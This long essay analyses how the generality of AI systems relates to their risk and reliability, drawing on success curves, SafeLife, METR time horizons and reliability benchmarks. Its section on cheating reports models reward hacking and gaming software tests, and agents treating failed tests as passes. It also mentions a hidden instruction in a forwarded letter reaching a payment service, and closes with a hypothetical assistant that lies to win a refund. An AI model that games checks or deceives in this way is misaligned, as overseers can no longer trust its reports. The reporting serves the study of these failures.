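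Safety work takes both people and time. Anthropic is moving more than 100 additional technical employees to safety-related work, Entrepreneur reports, on top of its six-week delay. Extra people can shorten the delay only where they can divide up the work, and a six-month trial of an assistant's effects on customers takes six months however many people work on it.

### Limiting breadth

If breadth makes guarantees slow, developers could build narrower systems. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) proposes something close to this. It describes a growing collection of AI services rather than one general agent. Each service performs particular tasks, and some develop new services. Together they could do everything people expect of a general agent. Language translation is Drexler's example of a service that could be safe even at a superhuman level.

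These narrow services need guarantees too. Twenty services that can all pass information to one another have the same 190 pairs as one assistant with twenty kinds of task, so the first release requires the same number of checks. Updates require fewer checks with separate services, because replacing one leaves the other nineteen unchanged, while retraining a single model may change any of its skills. The table assumes 30,000 trials per check, as in the earlier bank example.

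| Design | Checks after updating one skill | Trials |
|---|---|---|
| One model with 20 kinds of task | 210 | 6.3 million |
| 20 services that can all exchange information | 20 | 600,000 |
| 20 services linked only through a fixed central program | 2 | 60,000 |

The third design is the fastest to check, as long as the central program passes on only simple messages, such as a date or an account number. If it forwarded whole letters, an instruction hidden in one could still reach the payment service. So the wait for a guarantee can depend more on how the parts communicate than on how many there are.

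It also matters what makes a service narrow. Drexler allows a service to have broad knowledge of the world, because that knowledge improves translations. But if the twenty services are copies of one general model with different instructions, each has the skill to do the other nineteen jobs. Testers then have to show that each service's restrictions hold when somebody tries to talk it out of its role, whereas they could rely on an inability argument for a program that can only translate. A new version of the underlying model would also change all twenty services at once.

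Even properly separate services could be dangerous together. Checking every pair doesn't cover groups of three, and twenty services form 1,140 such groups. Shah and colleagues describe structural risks, which arise from interactions among many people, organisations or AI systems and which better controls on any one system would not have prevented. Drexler concedes that his model "brings ample risks", including that services could help people build dangerous general agents. He claims only that the model would mitigate the problem of controlling such agents.

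Other proposals would limit a system's autonomy or its intelligence. Limiting autonomy leaves fewer actions to check, for example when a person has to approve every payment. Limiting intelligence could keep inability arguments available only if the limit were low enough. On 30 November OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become, according to UA.News. A limit above the human level would still allow any harm that a skilled person could do.

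All the proposals to make systems more specialised concern breadth. Reducing steepness, the other kind of generality, would be a mistake because it would make failures harder to foresee without shortening any test. But limiting breadth has an economic cost. Narayanan and Kapoor describe the history of computing as a "ladder of generality", on which each step reduces the effort needed to get a computer to do a new task. A bank that used twenty separate programs would lose much of that saving. It would still have good reason to use a separate program for payments, where mistakes are expensive and the task is easy to define, but much less reason to use one for drafting letters that a clerk reads before they go out.

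## Failures on hard tasks

The other argument for extra risk is that, at equal capability, a system with a steeper success curve does worse on hard tasks, which may be the more dangerous ones. How much risk this adds depends on how much harm a failure does and whether the system has to attempt the task.

### The cost of a steep curve

Systems A, B and C from the earlier comparison all have a capability of 5 on a scale from 0 to 10, but A's curve is a perfect step, B's is flat at 50% and C's lies between them. Suppose that a failure does harm equal to the difficulty of the task, so that failing at difficulty 8 is four times as bad as failing at difficulty 2. The total harm is then

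∫ h · (1 − ψ(h)) dh = 50 − M

where 50 is the harm from failing at everything and M is the moment from the spread formula. Since S² = 2M − Ψ², the total also equals

50 − (Ψ² + S²) / 2

With capability Ψ fixed, a larger spread S means less harm, so the steepest curve results in the most harm. This depends on the assumption about harm, and the table adds two other assumptions, chosen so that failing at everything still results in a total harm of 50.

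| System | Harm equals difficulty | Every failure costs 5 | Harm equals 10 minus difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (steepest) | 37.5 | 25 | 12.5 |
| C | 35 | 25 | 15 |
| B (shallowest) | 25 | 25 | 25 |

If all failures are equally harmful, steepness makes no difference, and if failures on easy tasks are more harmful, the steepest system is the safest. Both patterns occur in practice. Freezing a stolen card is easy, but a bank assistant that fails to do it could cost the customer a month's salary. Comparing forty mortgages is much harder, but the customer will probably talk to an adviser before signing. Burden and Hernández-Orallo were therefore right to say only that hard tasks *may* be more dangerous. One reason to think so is that a mistake nobody can recognise may go uncorrected for a long time.

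The totals also assume that each system attempts every task. Suppose instead that each system declines any task on which its chance of success is below 85%, and that declining does no harm. A then attempts only tasks up to difficulty 5 and does no harm. C attempts the same tasks and fails one in ten, for a total harm of 1.25. B never reaches 85%, so it declines everything, which makes it safe but useless. A, the steepest system, therefore moves from worst to best of the three, although its skills are the same as before.

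Declining usually does some harm, since the customer has to wait for a person or go without help. If declining a task does a fixed fraction of the harm of failing at it, A's total harm is 37.5 times that fraction. B attempts everything, and its total is 25. A does less harm than B as long as declining is less than two thirds as bad as failing. Passing a mortgage question to a human adviser is probably well below that limit. In a medical emergency with no doctor within reach, declining may be as bad as failing, in which case A's total is 37.5 to B's 25.

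The operator also has to know A's limit. If the operator thinks A can manage tasks up to difficulty 6, A will attempt everything between 5 and 6, fail all of it and do 5.5 units of harm. Overestimating the limit by two units does 12 units of harm, about a third of what A did when its tasks weren't restricted. Underestimating it does no such harm but leaves undone some tasks A could have managed. A steep system's extra risk on hard tasks therefore comes mostly from not knowing its limit or ignoring it.

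### Whether capability stays fixed

The comparison holds capability constant, which developers seldom do. For a system with no spread, total harm is 50 − Ψ²/2, which falls to B's 25 when capability reaches about 7.1. If A's developers raised its limit from 5 to about 7.1, its total harm would match B's, even if A attempted every task.

The measurements on people, animals and older machines showed little sign that steepness falls as capability rises. Burden and Hernández-Orallo write that capability, generality and control can all affect one another, and that they are neither fully independent nor directly correlated. If so, a comparison that changes steepness but holds capability fixed may not describe any choice a developer faces.

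The trade-off is more plausible when resources are limited. A developer with a fixed training budget could spend it on making easy tasks more reliable or on occasional successes at hard ones. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues argue that the first is usually better. They suggest that a species that copes with two undemanding situations is more likely to thrive than one that copes only with a third, more demanding one. But they assume that the situations are equally common and equally rewarding. If failures at hard tasks do much more damage, a few extra successes there could be worth more than many on easy tasks.

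### Side effects in SafeLife

*Negative Side Effects and AI Agent Indicators* (Burden, Hernández-Orallo and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2021) gives some evidence on how harm varies with mastery of a task. It studies agents in SafeLife, a set of puzzles based on the Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die at each step depending on how many living neighbours they have. The agent has to create living cells on marked squares and then reach an exit within 1,000 steps. The board also starts with green cells. The agent gets no reward for leaving them alone and no penalty for destroying them, so damage to them represents harm that the designers forgot to forbid.

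The researchers measured this damage by simulating 1,000 further steps after the agent finished and comparing the result with how the same board would have developed without the agent. The score is 0 if the green cells are undisturbed and 1 if they are all gone. For example, an agent that destroys four of seven stable cells scores 4/7. The score can exceed 1 when an agent's interference makes extra green cells grow.

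The researchers trained agents with two learning algorithms, DQN and PPO, for 5, 10 and 30 million steps, and also tested an agent that moved at random. Each agent played 1,000 episodes at each of 13 difficulty settings.

| Agent | Pass rate | Average reward (maximum 1) | Side-effect score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, 5 million steps | 4.3% | 0.272 | 0.229 |
| DQN, 10 million | 9.8% | 0.417 | 0.268 |
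| DQN, 30 million | 29.9% | 0.495 | 0.247 |
| PPO, 5 million | 68.2% | 0.658 | 0.324 |
| PPO, 10 million | 67.8% | 0.676 | 0.241 |
| PPO, 30 million | 70.9% | 0.695 | 0.243 |
| Random | 9.7% | 0.181 | 0.688 |

More training did not make the agents correspondingly safer. DQN's pass rate rose sevenfold, but its side effects ended slightly higher than they started. PPO's side effects fell by a quarter, but nearly all of that drop came between 5 and 10 million steps, when its pass rate did not improve. The least trained DQN had the fewest side effects, but it passed fewer levels than the random agent. It explored only about 7% of the board on average, so it had little chance to damage anything.

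PPO's individual episodes show a clearer pattern than the averages. Side effects rose as the reward went from 0 to about 0.4 of the maximum, then fell more slowly as it approached 1. The agent did very little damage when it earned full reward. It also did very little when it earned none, perhaps because it was stuck in a loop. The researchers suggest that in the middle range the agent "only knows partially what to do". DQN's side effects depended much less on reward.

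If half-mastered tasks are the dangerous ones, a steep curve should reduce the risk because it leaves fewer of them. This is an inference, since Burden and colleagues did not measure generality in either sense. They grouped episodes by reward rather than difficulty, and earning half the reward in one episode is not the same as passing a level half the time. Side effects also increased with episode length, so their peak may come partly from agents that wandered for longer.

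The experiment raises a further problem for the claim that hard tasks are more dangerous. Burden and colleagues suggest that SafeLife may need two measures of difficulty, one for earning the reward and one for avoiding side effects. The benchmark's paper, *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), had already recommended separate settings for performance and safety. A level with green cells packed around the marked squares could be easy to finish but hard to finish without damage. Similarly, sending a payment takes a few taps, but making sure it goes to the right person can take much longer. A single score based on how hard a task is to finish would rate such tasks as easy, and therefore as safe under the claim.

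### Declining in practice

The SafeLife results suggested to the researchers that an agent's confidence could help separate tasks it has mastered from those where it should be more conservative. They tested this in a follow-up, *How Sure to Be Safe?* (Burden, Hernandez-Orallo and Heigeartaigh, 2022), using SafeLife and a second environment called Vase World. They found that the size of side effects depended on the difficulty of the task. They then wrapped existing agents in a rule that switched to a safety policy whenever confidence fell below a threshold. The rule gave combinations of performance and safety that the agents could not reach without it, and it is easy to add to an existing system because the agents don't need retraining.

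Language-model agents can also benefit from permission to stop. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) tested agents on ToolEmu, a benchmark of tasks that use software tools, and explicitly allowed them to quit. The agents became substantially safer and hardly less helpful. However, the study used only that benchmark and concerned risky and ambiguous situations, which are not always difficult. It also acknowledges that quitting is a coarse response when a clarifying question would do. For example, a bank assistant that is unsure which of two accounts a customer means should ask.

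Confidence is a poor guide when a system is competently doing the wrong thing. Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* describes an example from CoinRun, a video game where an agent has to collect a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent collected it about 95% of the time. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent skilfully jumped over obstacles and ran past the coin to the right-hand wall. The level was no harder than before, and neither steepness nor a difficulty score would have predicted the failure.

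Plaut and his collaborators let the agent ask for help from a mentor, who then took over for the rest of the level. The results were moderate at best. Some sophisticated methods for detecting unfamiliar situations did no better than asking at random. One of the two best methods asked with a fixed probability at every step, so an agent that was taking a long time would eventually get help. Plaut points out that this worked because running to the wrong place does no harm in CoinRun. An agent deleting the wrong files could do all its damage before it asked for help.

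Hard tasks raise similar timing problems. An operator may not know how hard a task is until the agent is halfway through it, and stopping there can be worse than never starting. If an agent moves half of a bank's customer records to a new system and then quits, staff have two incomplete sets to reconcile. The arithmetic in favour of A depends on A recognising a task beyond its limit before doing anything irreversible, and language models do not always decline tasks when they should.

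### Erratic failures in frontier models

The evidence so far concerns game-playing agents and simple rules. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, looked at how language models fail as tasks get longer and harder. They wanted to know whether a model that fails does the same wrong thing each time, as it would if it were pursuing the wrong goal, or something different each time. They gave models the same task repeatedly, usually at least 30 times, and split the error into two parts:

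error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the average result is from the right one, and variance measures how much the results differ from one another. "Error-incoherence" is the share of the error that comes from variance. It runs from 0, when the mistakes are perfectly consistent, to 1, when they have no consistent direction.

For the coding tasks, if a model's code passes a given software test on a share *p* of attempts, the error is 1 − *p* and the variance is *p*(1 − *p*), so the error-incoherence is *p*. A test that the model never passes therefore counts as a perfectly coherent failure. If the successes of A, B and C come by chance on each attempt, their error-incoherence over the whole scale is 0 for A, 0.18 for C and 0.5 for B. Among these three systems, those with steeper curves fail more consistently.

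The models in the study included Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. On science questions, software repairs and questions about safety, their errors became more incoherent the longer they reasoned or the more actions they took. Difficulty does not fully explain this, although harder questions usually come with longer reasoning. Among attempts at the same question, longer ones were more incoherent than shorter ones but about equally accurate.

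In the coding results, a rise in error-incoherence means a larger share of the failures are on tests the model sometimes passes. Many of the longer tasks were therefore probably half-mastered, like the middling episodes in SafeLife, rather than impossible for the model. A success curve with many half-mastered tasks is shallow. Hägele and colleagues did not compute steepness, so this is again an inference, but it suggests that the models they tested were some way from the sharp limit that makes declining so effective for A.

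Researchers found that averaging several answers to the same question divides the variance by the number of answers, so 32 answers should leave about 3% of the original variance. This is practical for a medical quiz but not for an agent that sends emails, because an email can't be averaged with other attempts once it has been sent.

Hägele and colleagues take their results as a sign that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than the consistent pursuit of a goal nobody intended. An online critique, *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, objects that error-incoherence is only the proportion of error that comes from variance. A model with a variance of one thousandth and a bias of one millionth hardly ever errs, yet nearly all of its error is "incoherent". The critique also points out that failing consistently for lack of ability is not the same as being disposed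 to do something harmful. System A, for example, fails every hard task in the same way but has no goal.

The critique also disputes the claim that larger models are often more incoherent. In the Qwen3 models, errors on easy questions became more coherent with size, while errors on the hardest questions became less coherent, though that trend was noisy. In another family, Gemma 3, incoherence fell with size in four of five groups of questions. Hägele and colleagues replied that they agreed with some of the points and that the word "coherence" had caused confusion. In their revised account, they call the relationship between incoherence and intelligence inconsistent and the effect of long tasks their most robust finding. The critique accepts that effect too, so it is the study's most reliable result. The models tested date from the summer of 2025 or earlier, and much stronger ones have appeared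 since.

### Cheating when honest work is difficult

Some failures on hard tasks are systematic. One example is reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend, such as reading the answer from a hidden file. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested how often five models did this in Wordle, the Tower of Hanoi and the 15-puzzle. In each game, a model could find a hidden solution or exploit a bug. The researchers set five levels of difficulty by allowing fewer guesses, adding disks or shuffling the puzzle more. For most models and games, cheating became more common with every increase in difficulty. The individual rates are rough because each combination had only ten games. The difficulty scale is good, though, because it is based on the puzzles, not the models' results.

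A model that follows the rules of an easy game may try to get around the rules of a hard one. This is the most direct support for the claim that hard tasks are more dangerous, and it applies even when the stakes are no higher. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests models in the same situation by pairing difficult assignments in fields such as mathematical research and coding with opportunities to cheat.

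Factors other than difficulty also affect how often agents cheat. *BAITBENCH* (2026) gave agents machine-learning tasks with shortcuts planted in the data. Cheating fell as the datasets grew, which the researchers attribute to honest work becoming easier. Agents cheated most often, at 82.5%, on a task where the same entities appeared in the training and test data. The rate was only 16.3% on a task where honest success was impossible because the data contained no pattern to learn. This was partly because agents frequently looked at the test answers in that task, but the researchers counted this as cheating only if the submitted solution used them. Telling agents to produce valid solutions did not reliably reduce cheating, and one model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, cheated 8.3 percentage points more often when told to do so.

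These consistent failures are compatible with the erratic ones. Hägele and colleagues chose tasks where, in their view, a high score was the same as the intended result. They expect bias to dominate where the two differ, as they do when a task has a planted shortcut. A frontier model may therefore fail erratically at a hard task without a shortcut but fail the same way each time at a hard task with one.

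Cheating also makes it harder to find a system's limit. Suppose A cheats on 90% of tasks above difficulty 5 and the grader doesn't notice. Its measured success rate on those tasks is then 90%, so the 85% rule no longer rules out any tasks. If a cheated task does as much harm as a failed one, A again does the full 37.5 units of harm, while the operator believes it is reliable on nearly everything.

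A model's internal activity might show that a task is going badly even when its score does not. *Breaking Bad* (Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) used everyday stories to find a pattern of activity that corresponds to a task going badly. In three open models, this signal rose as failures accumulated, and on difficult or impossible coding tasks it rose over the turns before the model cheated. In GPT-OSS, one of the three, the signal distinguished cheating from honest success but not from honest failure. This is a weakness if the signal is used to detect cheating, but less of one if it is used to trigger the agent to decline, because the agent should probably have stopped in both cases. The signal can also be damaged. Suppressing it moderately in the Qwen model reduced cheating, but after further suppression the agent began treating failed tests as passes.

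## Whether AI systems are reliable on easy tasks

Declining hard tasks makes a system safe only if it is dependable on the easy tasks it still attempts. According to the 2020 paper, a more general system will be, since anyone who knows that a task is easy can count on the system to succeed. "General" here means that the system's success rate falls steeply at some level of difficulty. Today's language models are far broader than the systems of 2020, so their record shows whether a system that does many kinds of task also becomes dependable on the easy ones.

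### The 2024 study in *Nature*

Hernández-Orallo, who co-wrote the 2020 paper, later led a large test of this. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues published the results in *Nature* in 2024 as *Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable*. They put thousands of questions to older and newer models from OpenAI's GPT, Meta's LLaMA and the openly developed BLOOM families. The questions covered addition, anagrams, geography, science and transformations of information, such as rewriting a date. The researchers sorted the answers into correct, incorrect and avoidant (the model said it couldn't answer or needed more information), and compared the results with how difficult people considered the tasks.

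The models did worse on tasks that people find hard, so human difficulty was somewhat useful for predicting their performance. But they also made mistakes on the easiest tasks, and the newer models had improved mainly on hard ones. In a Universitat Politècnica de València press release, *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*, one of the researchers says there is no "safe zone" where people can trust the models to work perfectly.

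Gains of that kind make a success curve shallower. System C from the earlier comparison solves 90% of tasks up to difficulty 5 and 10% of those from 5 to 10. Suppose its developers raise the second figure to 50% and leave the first unchanged. Its capability rises from 5 to 7, but its spread also rises, from 2.24 to 3.32, and its normalised generality falls from 0.8 to 0.48. The new version solves more of the harder tasks, but it is no more reliable on easy ones.

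The newer models also avoided fewer questions. Desmarais (2024) reports in *New AI models are more likely to give a wrong answer* that avoidant answers dropped significantly between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In Engadget's *Advanced AI chatbots are less likely to admit they don't have all the answers*, Hernández-Orallo says that the models "are answering almost everything these days," which produces more correct and more incorrect answers. As a hypothetical example, suppose an old model answers 60 out of 100 questions and gets 40 right, while a new one answers 99 and gets 65 right. Accuracy rises from 40% to 65%, and the number of wrong answers rises from 20 to 34. The models did not avoid questions more often as difficulty increased, whereas people tend to hold back when a problem is beyond them.

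A prompt phrasing that worked well on complex tasks could produce wrong answers on simple ones, so users can't assume that a phrasing tested on a hard question will work on an easy one. Human checking didn't solve the problem either. According to IBM's *Large(r) language models*, people often judged wrong answers to be correct even when they could say they weren't sure.

Zhou and colleagues later published what they call anecdotal examples from newer models. OpenAI's o1-preview, which reasons at length before it answers, unscrambled "tnelcccerneiumleoes" into "electroluminescence" but turned "myyum" into "mummy", which has one M too many, instead of "yummy". Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved a very complicated geography question but missed a much simpler one whose answer was Munich. On some of the hardest tasks, the o1 models thought for 50 to more than 140 seconds and then gave a wrong answer instead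 of declining. The researchers chose the pairs of hard and easy tasks to illustrate the problem, so the examples show that such failures happened but not how often.

Science Media Centre Spain's *Worsens the reliability of large language models, such as generative AI* (2024) contains outside experts' criticisms of the journal article. Pablo Haya Coll pointed out that the journal had received the article in June 2023, over a year before publication. He tried o1-preview on the article's example prompts and found that it did significantly better on problems GPT-4 had failed. Josep Curto noted that the human participants were not experts. Andreas Kaltenbrunner objected that anagrams, sums and place names are particularly difficult for language models, and doubted that many people use the models for them.

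Kaltenbrunner's objection makes the failures less alarming in practice, because failing at a task that nobody requests does little harm. But Kaltenbrunner also concedes that tasks can be easy for people and hard for the models, and users who judge difficulty by what people find easy will be wrong about those tasks.

### Tests on newer models

*Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025), from Google DeepMind, reports that even models that think before answering consistently failed on reasoning problems that are easy for people. One set was made up of well-known puzzles that the researchers had made trivial. Such a puzzle might ask how to get a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river in a boat with room for all three. Models that excelled at the original puzzles tended to fail the trivial versions, and their patterns of error suggested that they had memorised the originals.

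*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough retest. The researchers tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two benchmarks. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were among the newest models. GAIA has 165 questions for a general assistant, in three levels that range from simple lookups to tasks needing many steps and tools. τ-bench simulates customer service, and the researchers used its airline tasks. Over those 24 months, accuracy rose steadily, but reliability improved only moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA.

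One part of reliability is whether an agent gets the same result each time. The researchers ran each task five times and averaged this quantity over all tasks:

(2*p* − 1)²

Here *p* is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds. An agent scores 1 on a task if it always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. If chance determines whether each attempt succeeds, the true scores of systems A, B and C are 1, 0 and 0.64. With only five runs, the average measured scores rise to about 0.2 for B and 0.71 for C, so the measure slightly overstates how consistent erratic agents are. Even so, all 15 models scored low. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways of approaching a task.

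A system with a steep curve should be inconsistent only on tasks near its limit. Rabanser and colleagues looked for this pattern across GAIA's three levels and mostly didn't find it. For some models, consistency fell as tasks got harder, which is compatible with a steep curve and a limit near the top level. For others it rose, so results varied most on the easy tasks. The results for those models give the least support to the claim that AI systems are reliable on easy tasks, although three levels are too few to trace a curve.

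The researchers also reworded the instructions without changing their meaning, as when one customer writes "cancel my subscription" and another writes "end my plan". Most of the leading models coped with this on τ-bench, but several did markedly worse on GAIA. Most models recovered well from simulated server errors and timeouts, even though these seem like a more serious disturbance than rewording.

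An agent that could predict which tasks it was likely to fail could still be dependable, because it could hand those tasks to a person. In newer models, average confidence is closer to the average success rate. But on τ-bench, most models' confidence was no better than chance at separating successes from failures, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. The agents also rated their confidence after finishing the task, when a mistake such as a wrong refund would already have gone through.

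Some apparent failures on easy tasks come from faults in the test. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, and when Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26, accuracy rose significantly. Such errors matter most on easy tasks, where real failures are rare and a few wrong answer keys can account for much of the measured failure rate. Among other limits, the study used only two benchmarks with a single software setup for each, and other setups could give quite different results.

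Evidence from medicine is mixed. *Beyond accuracy* tested 12 models as tools for automating medical assessments, with three runs each. Several made no mistakes in the runs they completed but did not complete all three. A model that completes two runs perfectly and fails the third is 100% accurate on the work it finishes but succeeds only two thirds of the time. By contrast, *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* found almost perfect accuracy on multiple-choice questions, with errors concentrated in questions about probability and in areas where the science is still changing. This largely supports the claim that AI systems are predictable on easy tasks, since a doctor could learn which questions not to give the models. However, the study covers one narrow subject, and the paper cautions against equating its results with clinical reliability.

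### Time horizons as success curves

METR's time horizons provide a way to look at success over a much wider range of difficulty. In the method that *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced, the difficulty of a task is the time a skilled person needs for it. METR fits an S-shaped logistic curve to each model's results:

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^β)

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* the length of the task and *h* the 50% horizon. A larger β means a steeper curve, so β corresponds to generality in the measured sense, on a scale where every doubling of task length counts as an equal step. METR (2026) gives the horizon for any success rate *p* as

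*h* × (1/*p* − 1)^(1/β)

The Decoder reported that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes (289 minutes) and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes on METR's older set of tasks. Since 1/0.8 − 1 is a quarter, β is ln 4 / ln(289/27), or about 0.585. The 99% horizon is then 289 × (1/99)^(1/0.585) minutes, or about 7 seconds. Taken literally, this means a model that completes half of five-hour tasks is 99% reliable only on tasks that take a person a few seconds.

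That figure is too uncertain to rely on. METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it reports no 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short. A few broken tasks could also distort the result. The calculation above uses no measurement near 99% and depends entirely on the shape of the curve between and beyond two points. Other common curves through the same two points give very different answers.

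| Curve through Opus 4.5's two horizons | Calculated 99% horizon |
|---|---|
| Normal | 25 seconds |
| Logistic | 7 seconds |
| Weibull | 2.5 seconds |
| Cauchy | less than a billionth of a second |

The Cauchy curve gives an absurd answer because it allows for many failures on tasks far below the model's limit. When METR tested several curves on held-out results, the Weibull and logistic curves did about equally well, so there is little reason to prefer the 7-second estimate to the 2.5-second one. A system that failed 2% of even the shortest tasks would have no 99% horizon.

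METR also notes that models occasionally fail tasks that should be very easy, which the logistic curve does not account for. These failures have a large effect on the fit. When METR changed Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, the 80% horizon almost doubled, to over 2 hours. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were better than the real ones, because the curve could now be much steeper. With those figures, the calculated 99% horizon rises from less than half a minute to roughly 4 minutes. The occasional failures on short tasks are therefore most of the reason the calculated 99% horizon is so low.

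The curve can also miss a sharp drop in success on long tasks. *How to game the METR plot* points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours and on none lasting two to four, while the fitted curve gave it a 50% horizon of only 59 minutes. It also warns that this part of the scale had just 14 samples, so the drop could come from the particular tasks METR used.

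### Whether curves are getting steeper

If models' logistic curves were getting steeper as the models became more capable, failures on easy tasks should become rare. The table compares four models. The figures for o3 and GPT-5 are METR's, as relayed by tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*. Those for Claude Mythos Preview come from METR and a June 2026 report by the Forecasting Research Institute. The last two columns are calculated from the logistic curve. Spread is measured in doublings of task length, and a lower spread means a steeper curve.

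| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Spread | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1 h 32 min | 20 min | 2.9 | 35 seconds |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 3.2 | 29 seconds |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 4.5 | 7 seconds |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 h | 3 h 6 min | at least 3.1 | at most 4 minutes |

From o3 to Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon tripled, while the 80% horizon grew by only a third. The gains came mainly on long tasks, as in the *Nature* study, and the curves became shallower. Mythos Preview seems to reverse this trend, but the reversal is doubtful for several reasons. Its 50% horizon is a lower bound, because METR has too few long tasks to measure it properly. If the true figure were 32 hours and the 80% horizon stayed the same, the spread would be 4.4, almost as high as for Opus 4.5, and the 99% horizon would be about 50 seconds. METR had also moved to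 a larger set of tasks by then, and in March 2026 it corrected a mistake that had made its earlier curves slightly too shallow.

METR's own check suggests that these differences in slope mean little. Of the methods it compared for predicting a model's results on tasks left out of the fit, giving every model the same slope worked best. According to the March analysis, the choice of tasks also often makes the 50% horizon uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. One of METR's authors (2026) had written in an earlier post on the measure's limitations that many people overstate its precision.

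If models' curves shared a slope, reliability on easy tasks would still improve as capability grew. All the horizons would grow in proportion, so a model with ten times the 50% horizon of another would also have ten times its 99% horizon. METR expects something similar, since its 50% and 80% horizons have followed very similar trends. More tasks would become dependable because greater capability had moved the whole curve to the right, without changing its steepness.

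Later measurements have not settled the matter. METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same software. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, the model's 50% horizon ranged from 11.3 to over 270 hours, depending on how METR counted the cheating. A slope calculated from such a range would be meaningless. In November, METR published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to its full title, these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

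AI systems may perform worse on real work than on METR's tasks, which have clear instructions and can be marked by a computer. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares METR-based forecasts with data on OpenAI's internal use of AI. Between June and October 2026, the length of the real research tasks that the company's AI could complete with 80% success grew much more slowly than the forecasts implied. This evidence concerns research projects, which few people would call easy, but unclear instructions and missing background can make short requests harder too.

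### Who decides what is easy

The 2020 claim requires someone to know how difficult a task is. Most users judge that by how hard the task would be for a person, and METR's scale similarly uses human working time. On METR's data, this scale is least useful for short tasks. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take a person 2 minutes were about as hard for these systems as tasks that take 30 minutes, and difficulty changed little in between. Someone who gives an agent only short jobs therefore gains little reliability by choosing 5-minute jobs over 25-minute ones.

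Tasks of similar length also vary in difficulty. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third and had mixed results on the rest. If every attempt had been a coin toss, only about 3% of tasks would have given the same result in all six attempts. Most of the failures near GPT-5's horizon were therefore repeatable. Something other than length made those tasks hard for it, and a difficulty scale that included that factor would give a steeper curve.

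Longer reasoning can make human judgement of difficulty an even poorer guide to which questions a model will get wrong. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) used a probe, a simple predictor that reads a model's internal activity before the model answers, to estimate how hard each question was for GPT-OSS-20B. The correlation between this estimate and how hard people find the questions fell from about 0.65 to about 0.45 as the model reasoned for longer. The model was solving more of the questions that people find hard, so its remaining failures were less related to human difficulty.

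The differences between kinds of task are larger still. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found similar exponential growth in other fields, such as self-driving and using a computer's screen and mouse, but very different horizons. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. If one kind of task has a horizon of ten hours and another has a horizon a thousand times shorter, or 36 seconds, the system will usually succeed at a ten-minute job of the first kind and usually fail at one of the second. Users of a general system therefore have many such limits to learn, while users of a narrow system have only one.

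METR's November update included tasks that depend on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Scoring an argument may not take long, so the task could look easy if difficulty is measured by how long people take.

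Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticizes the human side of the comparison, because METR's times come from a very small and biased sample of people doing contrived tasks. People also make mistakes on easy work. Research mentioned in METR's March post suggests that they fail at between one in 200 and one in 100 trivial tasks, so a bank deciding whether to replace a clerk might ask when the assistant is more reliable than the clerk, rather than when it is perfect. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* uses that standard. It takes the longest tasks on which a model is more reliable than the people METR timed, and finds that their length doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period. But equal failure rates don't make the assistant as safe as the clerk, because a clerk who can't read a form will usually ask about it, while the *Nature*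 study found that models were increasingly likely to answer anyway.

Generality has not made AI systems reliable on all the tasks that people consider easy. Newer models fail at fewer of these tasks, mostly because they are more capable, and there is no good evidence that their success rates fall more sharply as tasks get harder. Their failures might look more orderly on a scale based on how hard tasks are for models, but a bank's customers don't have such a scale and will keep treating a request as easy if it would be easy for a clerk.

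## Predicting a general system's behaviour

A bank's customers judge whether its assistant can handle a request by how hard the request would be for a clerk. The bank can predict more accurately by recording which requests the assistant gets wrong and looking for what they have in common. But it first has to decide what to predict. If a customer asks the assistant to get a refund from an airline, the bank might want to know whether the refund will arrive, what the assistant will do to get it, or whether anyone will be harmed. If the assistant always gets the refund, but sometimes by lying about a death in the family, the bank can predict only that the refund will arrive.

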